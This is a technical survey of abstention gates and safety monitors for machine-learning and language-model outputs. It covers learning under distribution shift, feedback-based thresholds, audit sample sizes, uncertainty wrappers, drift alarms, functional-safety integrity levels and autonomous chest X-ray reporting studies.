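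This works because the true rule $f$ is one of the possible rivals. It agrees with $h$ on all the training examples, so if $h$ were wrong on more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the deployment inputs, the algorithm could have picked $f$ as the next rival and would not have stopped. Each round removes more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the deployment inputs, so there are fewer than $1/\varepsilon$ rounds.

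Suppose a sensor reading is safe when it lies in some unknown interval. In the training data, readings from 20 to 30 were safe, and the nearest unsafe readings were 15 and 36. Every interval that fits these data includes 25 and excludes 500, even though the data contain no reading near 500. These intervals differ only between 15 and 20 and between 30 and 36. A learner that rejects readings in those two gaps makes no errors, even if that means rejecting most deployment readings.

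If all the training readings were unsafe, the safe interval must lie within one gap between neighbouring readings, but it could be any gap. Rejecting every gap would mean rejecting almost every new reading. The learner can instead reject only the gaps that contain more than $k$ deployment readings and call everything else unsafe. It then makes at most $k$ errors, because it can be wrong only about readings in the safe interval, and a gap it doesn't reject contains at most $k$ deployment readings. Without the deployment readings, it couldn't choose which gaps to reject.

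The same reasoning protects against an attacker who finds one input that $h$ gets wrong and submits it thousands of times. A gate that decided what to accept before seeing the deployment inputs would release that error every time. Goldwasser and colleagues ran two tests on handwritten letters, one that repeated a classifier's errors and one that mixed in capitals it had never seen. Most of what a version of Rejectron that doesn't need labels rejected was repeated errors in the first test and capitals in the second.

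### What the guarantee costs

The guarantee has two sides. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$P_Q(\text{released and wrong})\le 2\varepsilon^*, \qquad P_P(\text{rejected})\le\varepsilon^*, \qquad \varepsilon^*=\sqrt{\frac{8d\ln(2n)}{n}}+\frac{8\ln(16/\delta)}{n}.$$

Here $d$ is the VC dimension of the class, the largest number of inputs that its rules can label in every possible way. It is 2 for intervals and one more than the number of features for linear rules.

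The first limit applies to wrong answers as a share of all deployment cases, so the error rate among answered cases can be higher, as with conformal abstention. The second applies only to rejections of inputs like those in training, because no method can limit rejections of new kinds of input. If the deployment inputs have nothing in common with the training inputs, the learner may have to reject them all. In general, the rejection rate on the deployment distribution $Q$ is at most the rate on the training distribution $P$ plus the total variation distance between $P$ and $Q$.

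For intervals, with 10,000 examples of each kind and $\delta=0.05$, $\varepsilon^*$ is about 13%, and the theorem allows wrong answers on up to 26% of deployment cases. With a million examples of each kind, it allows wrong answers on up to 3.1% of deployment cases and rejections of up to 1.5% of old inputs. A linear rule with 1,000 features would need about 700 million examples of each kind for the same guarantee.

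A better algorithm could improve the constants but not the general rate. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for some classes and some pairs of distributions, every learner's expected error and rejection rates add up to at least a constant times $\sqrt{d/n}$, no matter how many unlabelled inputs it sees. Without a shift, the error rate is roughly proportional to $d/n$. Halving the guaranteed rate therefore takes about four times as much data under shift, rather than twice as much.

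Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, avoid this lower bound by returning to Chow's cost model, in which an error costs 1 and an abstention costs $c$. Their method chooses abstentions that minimise the worst total cost over all the rules that fit the training data. Since the true rule is one of these, the actual cost can't exceed that worst case. On average,

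$$\text{cost per case}\ \le\ c\,d_{TV}(P,Q)+\frac{2d\log_2(3n)}{n}.$$

For intervals and 10,000 examples, the last term is only 0.006. The method incurs a loss for abstaining where the distributions differ, but it doesn't separately limit rejections of old inputs, the requirement that made the PQ guarantee demanding.

Both results require the labelling rule to stay the same. They would cover lung scans with signs of a new disease if the same rule still determined which scans were abnormal, but not a change in the law that made previously correct answers wrong. The class $C$ must also contain the true rule, or one close to it. If the best rule in $C$ is wrong on a share $\eta$ of cases both before and after the shift, no method can in general keep both errors and rejections below the order of $\sqrt\eta$. If $\eta$ is 1%, errors or rejections can therefore be of the order of 10%.

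### Accepting or rejecting the whole workload

A learner can also accept or reject all the deployment inputs together. In *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024) require such a learner to be sound and complete. Soundness means that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, if the learner accepts the deployment sample, its error rate in deployment is at most $\varepsilon$. Completeness means that it accepts with probability at least $1-\delta$ if the inputs have the same distribution as in training. Completeness is needed because a learner that always rejected would be sound.

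One of their methods compares moments, which are averages of the features and of products of up to $k$ features. If any moment differs noticeably between the two samples, the learner rejects. Otherwise, it fits a polynomial to the training data and answers with the polynomial's sign.

The method works for rules that always lie between two polynomials whose average squared gap is small in training. The squared gap is also a polynomial, so its average depends only on the moments. If the moments match in deployment, the gap is small there too, and the fitted polynomial remains accurate. But with 100 features and products of up to four, there are about 4.6 million moments to compare.

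Completeness limits rejections only when the workload hasn't changed at all. In *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, Goel, Shetty and colleagues (2024) point out that earlier algorithms could reject a whole test set because of a tiny shift. They give versions that tolerate shifts about as large as the permitted error. They also give the first PQ learners whose running time doesn't grow exponentially with the number of features, but only for certain training distributions, such as a Gaussian.

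*Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) proves that deciding whether to accept a whole sample is not much easier than deciding about each input, if the learner has to work for every training distribution. When a whole-sample learner rejects, it has told two samples apart, so some test on single inputs must distinguish them slightly better than chance. The paper's algorithm combines many such weak tests to divide the inputs into regions. In some regions the whole-sample learner accepts, and its rule can be used. Regions that contain almost only deployment inputs are rejected. The remaining regions contain so few deployment inputs that errors there hardly matter.

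Because of this equivalence, both tasks are believed to be computationally intractable even for linear rules, unless the training inputs have a convenient distribution. If the learner can ask for the correct labels of inputs it chooses, it can learn linear rules efficiently under any shift.

Progress under convenient distributions has been quick, but so far only for simple rules. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) gives a much faster PQ learner for rules of the form "these features are all present, or those are", when every combination of yes-or-no features is equally common in training. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) covers neural networks, but its fully polynomial-time algorithm is for networks with one hidden layer. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) extends Rejectron to sequences of actions,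 where a system imitating an expert can hand control back.

An engineer could apply Rejectron to a language model by making "is this answer right?" the yes-or-no question and using linear probes on the model's hidden states as the class $C$. With 4,096 numbers in each hidden state, a million graded answers would give an $\varepsilon^*$ of 69% and an error limit above 100%. The guarantee also requires some linear probe to be right about every answer, which is implausible. Even without the guarantee, an operator might train two probes to agree on graded answers and disagree as much as possible on new ones, then use their disagreements to choose which new answers to grade first.

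### Learning from users' feedback

Feedback on the answers can reveal changes, such as a new law, that the inputs can't. Lee, Jung and Park (2025), in *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback*, adjust a gate's threshold using only a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on each released answer. Their method, ExAUL, gives a weight to each of 1,000 possible thresholds. For each question, it draws a threshold at random according to the weights, then lowers the weights of thresholds that would have done badly.

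Over $T$ questions with an error limit $\alpha$, the scoring amounts to Chow's cost model with a penalty of 1 for an error and $\alpha+1/\sqrt T$ for an abstention. One piece of feedback can update the weights of many thresholds. If a user rejects an answer with a score of 0.8, every threshold up to 0.8 would have released the same wrong answer, so all of them lose weight. If the gate abstains, it receives no feedback on whether the answer was right.

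The guarantee doesn't require exchangeability, and it holds even if an adversary chooses each question after seeing the earlier answers. It comes from comparing the method with a threshold that never releases an answer and so makes no errors. Over many questions, the method's total loss is almost as low as that of any fixed threshold, including this one, so the method's error rate can't stay far above the limit for long.

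However, "long" can mean millions of questions. With 1,000 thresholds, $\delta=0.05$ and an answer rate of 50%, the bound allows the accepted error rate to exceed the limit by about 14 percentage points after 30,000 questions. Reducing that excess to one point takes about 6 million questions.

The measured results are much better than the bound. In a simulated conversation with GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, the error rate fell to about 11% after 15,000 questions, with a limit of 10%. Without a gate, it was 19%. The method adapted when the questions switched from TriviaQA to the harder Natural Questions, but not every mixture stayed under the limit. In streams of 60,000 questions with the same 10% limit, the error rate rose from 7.0% when a fifth of the questions came from the harder set to 13.8% when four-fifths did. The error rate on the harder questions was 16% to 21% throughout, and the guarantee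 doesn't set a separate limit for them.

The feedback in the question-answering tests came from a smaller model that could see the correct answer and agreed with human graders 92% of the time. Real users often ask because they don't know the answer, so they may give a plausible falsehood a thumbs-up. When that happens, the method controls the rate of complaints instead of the rate of errors. The theorem also assumes feedback on every released answer, which few products receive.

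In *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, Yu and Blanchard (2026) study a stream of ordinary inputs into which an adversary inserts others. Abstaining on an inserted input carries no penalty, and all labels follow one fixed rule. For some simple classes of rules, they prove that every learner, even with perfect feedback, can face a million-input stream on which it makes at least 31 errors or 500 needless abstentions on average. Their algorithms keep both counts growing more slowly than the stream, and a variant needs labels only for the inputs it answered. Like Rejectron, these algorithms depend on a known class of rules.

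### How many answers an audit needs

In a random audit, the operator draws released answers at random and pays someone to grade them. Suppose a gate's accepted error rate was 4% when the operator certified it, and the operator wants to know whether it has risen to 8%. The number of errors in the audit follows the binomial distribution, so the operator can choose an alarm level that a gate still at 4% would reach at most 5% of the time:

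| Answers graded | Alarm at | False alarm if the rate is still 4% | Detection if the rate is 8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 errors | 4.8% | 55% |
| 250 | 16 errors | 4.5% | 85% |
| 500 | 28 errors | 4.9% | 98% |

An audit of 100 answers detects a doubling of the error rate only slightly more than half the time. A reasonable minimum is 250 answers, though detecting a rise from 1% to 2% takes about four times as many.

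If the gate in the 10,000-case example releases its 8,000 answers in one day and the operator grades 1% of them, collecting 250 grades takes about three days. By then the gate has released about 25,000 answers, and at an error rate of 8%, about 2,000 of them are wrong. A sequential test, which checks the evidence after every grade, can be faster. By a standard approximation, it needs about 150 grades on average to detect the rise, with a 90% chance of detection and a 5% chance of a false alarm. A fixed audit with a 5% false-alarm rate, repeated every week, has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year.

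An audit requires no assumption about the model, the score or the cause of the change, so it works just as well if the workload got harder, the law changed or other users put pressure on the model. But the sample has to be random, and complaints aren't a random sample because people complain about errors they notice. The grades also have to be right. If a grader marks 4% of right answers as wrong, a gate with a true error rate of 4% will appear to have one of about 8%. Measuring the miss rate still requires grading withheld answers.

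### After a model update

An audit can show that an old certificate is no longer true, but a new threshold or an updated model needs a new certificate. The operator can reuse the old calibration questions if they still represent the workload and nobody trained the new model on them. The new model's answers still need grading, which takes little work for multiple-choice questions and much more when an expert has to read each answer.

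Saeed and colleagues recertified their models after retraining them on new tasks, using 160 graded items per task and a 10% error limit. On customer requests, the two models could then answer 45% and 67% of cases, with error rates of 4.5% and 3.5%. On financial news, the gates released only 5 answers from the smaller model, 2 of them wrong, and 22 from the larger one, 6 of them wrong. On the original tasks, the smaller model's error rate was 11.6%. Saeed and colleagues call certification on so few items fragile.

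Small samples also make it hard to decide whether to accept an update. In the same study, an update had to produce a statistically significant improvement in accuracy on 80 new items without losing more than five points on older tasks. This rule rejected every update on a control task where there was nothing to gain. It also rejected a useful update of the larger model in all three runs, because gains of 2.5 to 7.5 points were too small to be statistically significant on 80 items.

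### The uncertainty wrapper

Input checks assess each case before anyone knows whether the answer is right. *Uncertainty Wrappers for Data-Driven Models* (Kläs and Sembach, 2019) presents a systematic version that treats the model as a black box and separates three sources of error. Model fit is how often the model errs even under good conditions, input quality covers conditions that make a case harder, and scope compliance is whether the case belongs to the intended use.

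*Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (Groß, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) describes how this works for a model that recognises German traffic signs. The car's GPS position shows whether it is still in Germany. Rain, darkness and a dirty lens affect image quality. A decision tree divides the intended scope into groups of cases with similar error rates, such as images taken in heavy rain at night. Labelled calibration cases then give a cautious estimate of the error rate in each group.

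If that estimate is 2% and the chance of being out of scope is 1%, the chance of an error is at most 3%. The gate can withhold the answer if that bound is too high. *Towards Identifying and Managing Sources of Uncertainty in AI* (2018) points out that the estimate for a single image can't be right or wrong by itself. But a tester can measure the error rate of each group in the tree, and an expert can read the tree to see whether the groups make sense. One drawback is that the estimate jumps when a condition crosses a boundary in the tree, a problem that *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (2022) addresses.

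*Conformal Prediction and Uncertainty Wrapper* (Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) compared the two approaches. The wrapper gave the most reliable estimates for single answers, which conformal prediction wasn't designed to provide. For sets of candidates, a combination of the two adapted best to differences between cases.

The calibration data need as much scrutiny here as for any other certificate. Groß and colleagues used 329,280 calibration images, but these came from only 392 series of photographs. They copied each series 28 times and added simulated rain, dirt and other defects, using weather records and street locations to choose realistic combinations. The images therefore cover many conditions but are not 329,280 independent cases.

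Dependence matters again when a system combines several images of the same sign. If each of ten images has a 10% chance of being misread, multiplying those chances gives a one in ten billion chance that all ten are misread. But a sticker on the sign could make the model misread all ten, so the true chance might be close to 10%. Asking a language model the same question ten times has the same weakness.

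For a language model, scope checks could cover a document's language, date or jurisdiction, or whether a required attachment is present. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian's check for an employee identifier and an amount is an example. Such checks are practical because ordinary code can perform them. But the subject of a question can't be measured directly, as a position can with GPS, so checking it usually requires another learned classifier, which makes its own errors. Two questions can also pass every check and still differ greatly in difficulty.

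### Alarms for a changed workload

Drift alarms detect changes across a stream of cases instead of assessing each case alone. Saeed and colleagues tested several on streams of 200 ordinary items followed by 200 that were wholly or partly shifted. Some tracked the model's confidence, and others how far the inputs were from familiar data. When the subject changed or new categories appeared, the best of these caught 97% to 100% of fully shifted streams, usually within about a dozen items.

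The same alarms caught at most 1% of class-prior shifts, in which only the frequencies of the correct answers change. If a news service starts to receive mostly sports stories, each story still looks ordinary and the model remains just as confident. The alarm that worked counts the model's predicted labels in a window of 50 items and compares them with the usual frequencies:

$$\chi^2=\sum_j\frac{(\text{observed}_j-\text{expected}_j)^2}{\text{expected}_j}.$$

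If four topics are equally common, we expect each to appear 12.5 times in 50 predictions. If the model instead predicts "sports" 35 times and the others 5 times each, the statistic is 54, while chance alone would push it above 7.8 only about 5% of the time. This test detected 95% of the fully shifted streams for the smaller model and 99% for the larger one, after about 36 items. It needs no labels or access to the model's internals. On unshifted streams, it raised false alarms 6% and 10% of the time, somewhat more than the intended 5%.

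The detection rate is high, but the shift did little harm to accuracy. The larger fine-tuned model was right on 87% to 91% of the shifted news stories, compared with 91% on ordinary tasks, and the smaller one did better than usual because news stories were easy for it. A drift alarm shows that the workload has changed, but not whether the error rate has risen.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

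Distance from familiar data is a poor proxy for whether an answer is correct. When Saeed and colleagues used distance alone to predict which answers were wrong, the AUROC was 0.54 for the smaller model and 0.50, which is chance level, for the larger one.

The distance alarm can fire when the model is mostly right and miss cases where it is wrong. In one test, half of the customer requests fitted none of the listed categories. The alarm flagged 98% of these streams, but the larger model was still right 86% of the time, often by choosing "none of the above". When the researchers removed the correct option from questions, every answer was wrong, but the text was exactly as familiar as before because the distance measure did not include the options.

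The interval example shows how this can happen. All the rules that fit the training data give the same answer for a reading of 500, even though it is far from anything in that data. They give different answers for a reading of 33, which is close to familiar readings on both sides. Distance is only an indirect measure of what matters, which is whether the known examples determine the answer.

An automatic response to an alarm can therefore backfire. Saeed and colleagues switched to a stricter threshold after each alarm. On academic knowledge questions, this cut the share of streams that exceeded a 10% error limit from 98% to 44% for the smaller model and from 100% to 84% for the larger one. On the unfamiliar customer requests, it raised the smaller model's share from 20% to 38%, because the gate released fewer answers and those were no safer.

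### What an operator of a language model can use

| Evidence | Main cost | Main assumption | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlabelled inputs with Rejectron | Very large samples and heavy computation | The true rule is fixed and in a known class | Few wrong answers under any change in inputs |
| User feedback | Many rounds of use | Users recognise errors and report them | An average error rate near the limit over a long stream |
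| Random audits | Expert grading | Random sampling and correct grades | The error rate in the audited period |
| Scope and quality checks | Design work and labelled cases for each group | The checks capture what makes cases hard | Error rates for named groups, and exclusion of known unsuitable cases |
| Drift alarms | Little beyond logging | The change shows in what the alarm measures | That the workload has changed |

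For large language models, random audits are the most useful of these methods for checking the error-rate promise, because they measure the accepted error rate directly and an operator can enforce their assumptions. They are slow, though, and detect a change only after it has caused errors. Scope checks act before an answer is released, so an operator should use them wherever ordinary code can identify an unsuitable case. Drift alarms need few enough resources to run all the time and can signal when to grade more answers than usual. User feedback is worth collecting where people can check the result, as when a programmer runs suggested code.

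The guarantees for unlabelled data come closest to the competence promise, because a rule that passes Rejectron's test makes few errors on the released deployment inputs, wherever they came from. But these guarantees are not yet practical for language models, because nobody can name a manageable class of rules that contains the correct answers to open questions. The operator therefore has to buy labels, and the cost is moderate for a workload that changes slowly. At the rate Ren and colleagues labelled robot tasks, 250 grades would take at most two and a half hours, although a doctor or lawyer checking difficult answers would need much longer.

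## Testing the gate as a safety function

An operator learns from a random audit what share of the released answers are wrong, whereas an engineer approving a boiler cutout wants to know how often it fails to act when the boiler overheats. Functional safety, the branch of engineering that deals with such protective devices, has established ways to define, test and limit that failure rate. People who call an abstention gate a directly testable safety function are borrowing this field's terms, so the terms are worth applying strictly.

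### Demands, safe states and integrity levels

The field's basic standard is IEC 61508, and ISO/IEC's technical report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) takes its definition of a safety function from it. For the boiler, the safe state is one in which the burner gets no fuel. A demand is an occasion on which the safety function has to act, and the probability of failure on demand is the chance that it doesn't.

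IEC 61508 grades safety functions by safety integrity level, or SIL. For functions that seldom have to act, SIL 1 allows failure on fewer than 10% of demands. The limit falls tenfold with each level, to 0.01% for SIL 4.

For the gate, a demand is a case the model would get wrong, and the safe state is an abstention or a handover. The gate fails on demand when it releases the wrong answer, so its probability of failure on demand is the miss rate, not the accepted error rate. The gate in the 10,000-case example has a miss rate of 30%, which falls well short of SIL 1.

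Even this comparison is generous to the gate, because the percentages apply only to functions that have to act at most once a year. For functions that act more often, IEC 61508 limits dangerous failures per hour, and SIL 1 allows fewer than one in 100,000 hours. If the gate handled the 10,000 cases in a day, it would release 300 wrong answers, or 12.5 an hour. Many wrong answers do no harm, but the gate would meet the limit only if fewer than one in a million of those it released were dangerous.

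A low miss rate would not by itself qualify a gate for an integrity level either. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (Adler and Klaes, 2022) points out that the numerical targets in IEC 61508 cover only random hardware faults, such as a relay that burns out. The standard treats all software faults as systematic, meaning that the same cause always produces them until somebody changes the design. For software, it prescribes development methods at each level instead of a failure rate. A confidently wrong answer doesn't fit either category well. It may be as repeatable as a software fault, but there is no faulty line of code to correct, and engineers can describe its frequency only statistically.

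### What a tester can check directly

Ordinary code compares the score with the threshold, so a tester can check that part of the gate quickly and thoroughly:

| Part | What the tester does | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Injects scores just below, at and just above it | The gate releases only the scores that pass |
| Score format | Sends a blank, a word, or 90 instead of 0.90 | The gate withholds the answer |
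| Response time | Delays the score | The gate withholds the answer once the time limit passes |
| Start-up | Removes the configuration file | The gate withholds everything |
| Fallback | Follows a low-scoring case to its end | A person receives it and can act on it |
| Load | Sends a day's cases in an hour | A full queue never causes a release |

One test for each condition is usually enough, because the same code gives the same result each time. But many language model products display an answer word by word as the model writes it, before the whole answer can be scored. The log could then record that the gate withheld an answer the user had already read, so the tester has to check the user's screen as well.

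Timing can also serve as a trigger. Zoppi, Khokhar and colleagues (2024), in *Fail-Controlled Classifiers*, describe a watchdog timer that withholds a prediction when the classifier takes an unusually long or short time. The timer adds almost no overhead but catches only a few kinds of fault.

### How many wrong answers a test needs

None of these tests shows whether the score is low when the model is wrong. For that, the tester needs actual wrong answers, and the shortest possible test is one in which the gate withholds all $n$ of them. By the same arithmetic as for the smallest Clopper-Pearson certificate, supporting a miss rate below $r$ with 95% confidence takes

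$$n\ \ge\ \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-r)}.$$

The tester also has to grade all the right answers along the way to find the wrong ones:

| Limit on the miss rate | Level with the same limit | Wrong answers needed, all withheld | Labelled cases at a 10% base error rate | Labelled cases at a 1% base error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | SIL 1 | 29 | 290 | 2,900 |
| 1% | SIL 2 | 299 | 2,990 | 29,900 |
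| 0.1% | SIL 3 | 2,995 | 29,950 | 299,500 |
| 0.01% | SIL 4 | 29,956 | 299,560 | 2,995,600 |

The last two columns show that testing takes more questions when the model is better, because it gives fewer wrong answers. The table also understates how much testing a good gate is likely to need. A gate with a true miss rate of 0.5% would pass the test for a 1% limit only 22% of the time, because it would usually release at least one of the 299 wrong answers. A test that allows one release needs 473 wrong answers.

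At the stricter limits, grading errors become a problem. The test for 0.1% includes about 27,000 right answers. If graders mark one in a thousand of those as wrong, they create 27 false demands, and the gate will appear to fail on most of them because it correctly released the answers.

A tester could save money by searching for questions the model gets wrong instead of sampling the workload, but the miss rate would describe only the errors the search found. If the search favours obviously hard questions, on which the model tends to be unsure, the gate will look better than it is.

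Like the accepted error rate, an overall miss rate can hide a type of case on which the gate performs badly. Suppose a tenth of the wrong answers concern one type of contract, and the gate releases half of those but only 2% of the others. The overall miss rate is 6.8%, which is within the SIL 1 limit. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) proposes keeping a separate estimate for each combination of conditions, such as rain, wind and time of day, along with a measure of how much evidence supports it. The data needed grows quickly as conditions are added. Ten yes-or-no conditions give 1,024 combinations, and supporting a 1% limit in each would take about 306,000 wrong answers in total.

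### Common-cause failure

A common-cause failure occurs when one event disables several protections at once, or disables the equipment together with its protection. A power surge might jam a boiler's fuel valve open and also destroy the cutout. Engineers try to prevent this by giving the protection its own sensor, power supply and wiring.

A gate that uses the model's own confidence has no such separation. If the training data contained a widespread falsehood, the model may repeat it with confidence. Hu and Su's false consensus was also a common cause, since it affected both the answer and the score.

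The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) explains how this can happen with novel inputs. A network learns only the features it needs for its training task. If a new kind of object differs from familiar ones only in other features, the network represents it as something familiar. A detector that reads those representations can't identify the object as new because they omit the features that distinguish it.

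A defender of the gate can reasonably reply that the tester measures the miss rate on cases where the model was wrong, so the result already includes every cause that affected the answer and the score together. Independence matters when someone multiplies error rates, as with the ten images of one traffic sign. Suppose a second model checks the first, and each is wrong on 10% of cases. Multiplying would imply that the checker misses only 10% of the first model's errors. If half of those errors come from a falsehood that both models learned, the checker misses more than half. Testing the pair directly would reveal this without assuming independence.

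The reply is correct for the population tested, but it may not hold elsewhere. A new common cause can raise the miss rate without any change in the gate, and engineers have no theory like the physics of a thermocouple to rule that out. Dependence also matters when people rely on a further layer of protection. The errors that pass the gate may be the plausible ones, which human readers also tend to miss. If the gate releases 30% of errors and a reader normally catches 90%, more than 3% of all errors may therefore get past both.

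### Turning wrong outputs into omissions

Zoppi and colleagues tested how much a separate sensor helps. In dependable computing, engineers often prefer a component that sometimes gives no output to one that sometimes gives a wrong output, because the rest of the system can detect a missing output and respond to it. Their "fail-controlled classifiers" omit predictions that look wrong. The main measure is the share of wrong predictions omitted, which is one minus the miss rate.

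They used three collections of system measurements, covering network attacks, software errors, and air and oil leaks, and removed some types of fault from the training data so that these would be new at test time. One gate used the classifier's own highest probability, with a threshold of 0.8 or one set to omit about 15% of validation cases. Another used a decision tree to judge whether the input looked unfamiliar. The results for a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, were:

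| Gate | Network attacks | Air and oil leaks | Software errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own probability, threshold 0.8 | 99.8% missed, 0.1% withheld | over 99.9% missed, 0.05% withheld | 89% missed, 3% withheld |
| Own probability, adjusted threshold | 32% missed, 10% withheld | 91% missed, 4% withheld | 72% missed, 10% withheld |
| Input checker | 19% missed, 23% withheld | 1% missed, 13% withheld | 40% missed, 8% withheld |
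| Input checker and adjusted threshold | 18% missed, 24% withheld | 1% missed, 15% withheld | 26% missed, 16% withheld |

"Missed" is the share of wrong predictions that were released, and "withheld" is the share of all predictions that were not released. On the leak data, the forest was wrong on 12.6% of cases and almost always confident. The fixed threshold was nearly useless, while the input checker removed nearly all the errors and hardly any correct answers. This result is probably close to a best case, because a decision tree needs examples of unfamiliar data to learn to recognize it, and real unfamiliar data may not resemble those examples. Only the leak data produced miss rates under 10% for this classifier.

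A separate sensor isn't always better. In two of the three image tests that Zoppi and colleagues discuss in detail, the adjusted threshold on the model's probability gave a better balance between errors caught and right answers lost. The input checkers did very badly on photographs of fruit.

Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues (2026), in *Design, framework and benchmark of safety monitors for black-box classifiers*, combine several signals in a monitor called SPROUT. It compares the main classifier's output with other classifiers' outputs, adds measures of the input and the output probabilities, and trains another classifier to decide when to reject. In one network-intrusion test, the main classifier was wrong on 22.6% of cases, and SPROUT released none of these errors while rejecting almost no correct answers. On food photographs, it cut released errors from 16.7% to 3.3% of all cases, so it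 missed about 20% of the errors. It helped only slightly on two other image collections.

In the monitor for labelled tabular data, signals from other classifiers accounted for about 87% of the total input importance, and the main classifier's own probabilities for about 6%. This is evidence for diversity, but the extra classifiers made each decision four to five times slower. They were also trained on the same data as the main classifier, so a fault in that data could cause errors in all of them.

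Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, go further with a monitor that ignores the model's confidence. Like the uncertainty wrapper, it uses operating conditions such as weather, time of day and image contrast. From these it learns human-readable rules for when a car's object detector is unreliable. On their driving data, it prevented more hazards than other monitors while keeping the car available for use.

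### Chest X-rays reported without a radiologist

AI reporting of normal chest X-rays is a real application with unusually good data. If the tool is confident that a film shows nothing wrong, it reports the film as "normal" without a radiologist. All other films go to a radiologist. The gate can therefore release only one answer, and every abnormal film is a demand on the gate. The miss rate is the share of abnormal films that the tool reports as normal, which equals one minus sensitivity.

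Plesner, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, tested a commercial tool on films of 1,529 patients from four Danish hospitals. The radiology news site AuntMinnie identifies it as Oxipit's ChestLink. Three chest radiologists had judged 1,100 of the films abnormal, 617 of them critically so. The tool passed 130 films as normal, 10 of which were abnormal. It missed 0.9% of all abnormal films and 0.16% of the critical ones (one film).

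With 95% confidence, these counts support miss rates below about 1.5% and 0.8%. The second is under the SIL 2 limit, so a learned gate can reach such rates on a narrow task. But the tool released only 8.5% of the films, and 7.7% of those were abnormal. That error rate is high because most patients in the test were ill. All the films date from January 2020, weeks before Covid-19 reached Denmark, so the test couldn't show how the gate would treat a new lung disease.

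Plesner also led *Using AI to Identify Unremarkable Chest Radiographs for Automatic Reporting* (2024), a study of 1,961 patients that no longer counted minor findings as a reason to withhold a film. The tool cleared 24.5% of the unremarkable films at a threshold that missed 0.1% of the remarkable ones, and 52.7% at a threshold that missed 2%. The researchers derived these thresholds from the same films, so the miss rates still need to be confirmed on new ones. According to the Radiological Society of North America, Plesner wants a prospective trial before widespread use.

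Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, reviewed 11 studies and reconstructed most of the counts from published sensitivities and specificities. Three of these studies appear below with the Danish ones:

| Setting | Films | Abnormal films missed | Miss rate | Share released as normal | Accepted error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
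| Denmark, 2023 study | 1,529 | 10 of 1,100 | 0.9% | 8.5% | 7.7% |
| Denmark, 2024 study, strictest threshold | 1,961 | about 1 of 1,231 | 0.1% | 9% | 0.6% |
| Denmark, 2024 study, loosest threshold | 1,961 | about 25 of 1,231 | 2% | 21% | 6% |
| Singapore, hospital | 20,944 | 299 of 12,711 | 2.4% | 29% | 5% |
| United Arab Emirates, visa screening | 1,309,443 | 749 of 19,632 | 3.8% | 71.5% | 0.08% |
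| India, several sites | 1,012,851 | 1,011 of 3,033 | 33% | 99.8% | 0.1% |

As a safety function, the Indian system's gate failed on a third of its demands. Its accepted error rate was low, with only one abnormal film in every thousand released (0.1%), but only 0.3% of all its films were abnormal, so labeling every film "normal" would have given an error rate of just 0.3%. The 2023 Danish gate had a far higher accepted error rate but a far lower miss rate.

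Vasilev and colleagues conclude that such systems are ready for clinical practice, but two of their figures need careful reading. The 28% they list as the share automated in the 2023 Danish study is a share of the normal films only. They give 53% for a Dutch study, but the study itself, *Performance of AI to exclude normal chest radiographs to reduce radiologists’ workload*, reports a possible 15% cut in reporting work.

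Their most impressive result comes from a Moscow screening programme that Vasilev also led. The tool cleared 54.8% of 575,549 films and missed 290 abnormal ones, for a miss rate of 0.1%. That rate assumes every film the tool held back was abnormal, which would mean that about 45% of films in a preventive screening programme were abnormal. The review gives the usual share of abnormal chest films as 1% to 20%. If 5% were abnormal, the miss rate would be about 1%.

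Running the gate without letting it decide anything is a safer way to collect evidence. *Primary Care Doctors’ Perspectives and Experiences* describes a clinic in Singapore that has used AI since January 2025 to sort its 300 to 450 chest films a month, while radiologists still report all of them. If a fifth of the films were abnormal, the clinic would need about four months to collect 299 demands and more than three years to collect 2,995.

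### Whether the fallback is safe

Withholding an answer may not be safe in the way that cutting off a boiler's fuel is. Zoppi and colleagues note that a train can stop when a component gives no output, but an aircraft in flight can't. A medical assistant that declines to answer someone with chest pain reaches a safe state only if it also directs the person to emergency care. Sometimes the best response is to gather more information. In the National Academies' example, a car that can't identify an object 100 metres ahead should slow down and move closer until it can.

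When the fallback is a person, that person's errors count too. In the 10,000-case example, the gate sends 2,000 cases to reviewers. If they get 10% of those wrong, the whole system makes 500 errors instead of 300. If they are rushed and get 35% wrong, it makes 1,000, as many as the model makes with no gate.

In the 2023 Danish study, the radiologists' routine reports missed 28% of all abnormal films and 6.5% of the critical ones, so the fallback missed far more than the gate did. The comparison probably makes the tool look better than it is, because a radiologist may leave out a finding that doesn't matter for the patient. In the 2024 study, radiologists' reports had fewer critical misses than the AI at a similar overall sensitivity. AuntMinnie's *Can AI help rule out ‘unremarkable’ chest x-rays?* quotes Plesner explaining that radiologists take the clinical situation into account and the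 AI does not.

Staff capacity needs a separate test. At five minutes per case, reviewing 2,000 withheld cases a day takes 21 people working eight hours each. On the harder workload described earlier, the same gate withholds 3,111 cases a day, which takes 33 people. With the original staff, the backlog would grow by about 1,100 cases a day. Patients or customers would face increasingly long waits even though the gate was working correctly, and a manager could clear the queue at once by lowering the threshold.

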